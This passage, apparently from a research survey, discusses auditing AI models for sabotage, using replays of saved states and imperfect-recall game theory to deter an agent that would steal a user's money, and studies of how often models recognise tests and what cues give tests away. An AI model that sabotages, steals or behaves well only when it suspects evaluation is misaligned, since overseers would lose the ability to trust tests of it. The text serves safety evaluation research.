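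Anthropic tested its audit on three planted saboteurs and on harmless models. The automated auditor identified only one of the three. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts. The human auditor put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97 percent for the saboteurs and below 50 percent for the harmless models, so the audit separated the two groups but still raised some suspicion about harmless models. The saboteurs were overt, and the result may not carry over to a model that hides its aims well.

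### When a replay looks like the real event

A model restarted from a saved state assigns the same probabilities to its next words as it did originally, apart from rounding errors, until something new enters its context. If the model has any tendency to misbehave in that state, enough replays will show it.

Game theorists call this situation imperfect recall, in which a player forgets earlier moves or cannot tell which of several decision points it has reached. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* connects it to older puzzles such as the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two junctions apart and so must choose the same way at both. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) applies the idea to an AI agent that developers test in simulation before release and that must then act without knowing what it did in the test.

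*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) works through an example. An AI agent manages a user's money. Investing it is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation and, if it steals there, never gives it the money, so the agent gets 0. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality and steals with the same probability p in both. Its expected payoff is

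(1−p)² + 3p(1−p) = −2p² + p + 1.

The agent's expected payoff is largest at p = 1/4, where it is 1.125. The agent then steals real money with probability 3/4 · 1/4, or about 19 percent, since it must first pass the simulation. If it could tell the simulation from reality, it would invest in the simulation, steal in reality and get 3 every time.

With n simulations, the expected payoff in the same calculation becomes (1−p)ⁿ(1+2p). For n = 2 or more, this is largest at p = 0, so two simulations are enough to make honesty the agent's best strategy. In general, if stealing is worth R times as much as investing, R − 1 simulations are enough. If an agent could gain a hundred times as much by stealing, 99 simulations would be needed, which a developer with a saved state can easily run.

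*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies such repeated tests more generally. The probability that an agent with a fixed tendency to misbehave goes unnoticed falls exponentially with the number of tests. But an agent that may meet several kinds of situation after release might always behave well in one because it hopes to gain more by misbehaving in another. Replays of a single saved state cover only one situation, but the tests must cover all those in which the agent has something to gain by misbehaving.

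### How well models recognise tests

The deterrent disappears if the system can recognise a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish two signs that could reveal one. The environment may look artificial, for example because a simulated tool returns implausible results, or the task itself may be suspicious, since a model rarely meets an easy opportunity for sabotage in ordinary use.

Researchers improved the simulated environment by copying the instructions and tools of a real coding assistant. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one from a simulation of similar tasks. The best model picked out the simulation 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage tasks, all the models still rated the simulations as more test-like than real use.

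Souly and colleagues also counted how often the models raised the possibility of a test without being asked:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

These figures cover only what the models wrote, so they leave out any model that recognised a test but did not mention it.

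Using material from real deployments makes simulations more convincing. Anthropic reports giving an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, then measuring how often a model shown both an audit and a real transcript mistook the audit for the real one. For audits of reward hacking, the share mistaken for real rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits were not misleading, at least in this experiment.

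A developer can also start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million of them, from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, to forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series will misbehave after release. One experiment checks whether models are less likely to suspect a test in these conversations than in hand-written scenarios. Most of the data come from chat without file attachments or coding sessions, so the forecasts are less informative about agents that work with files and tools.

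Reused conversations can also carry traces of the model that wrote them. A common method is to remove the last reply and have a different model write a new one, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether this hides the original model. Models from several families estimated the probability that a conversation came from a test, and their estimates depended on whether a Claude model or a GPT or Gemini model had written it. The gap remained even after the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages. Some apparent test recognition may therefore be a reaction to another model's style. *EvalDetectBench* recommends using conversations from the same model family as the judge, as developers already do when they replay a model's own saved conversations.

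Edited histories raise a similar problem if a model can tell that someone else wrote part of its supposed past, which *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates. One of its tests uses 500 prepared transcripts to place a model partway through a series of harmful actions, and records whether the model points out what has gone wrong. To pass consistently, a harmful model would have to flag the actions in prepared histories but never its own harmful actions in real ones, which requires reliably telling the two apart.

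The environment and task in a replayed event were real, so a replay avoids both giveaways that Souly and colleagues describe, at least until the developer adds a new question. But it can only cover situations the model has already been in, and the most dangerous opportunities may not have come up yet.
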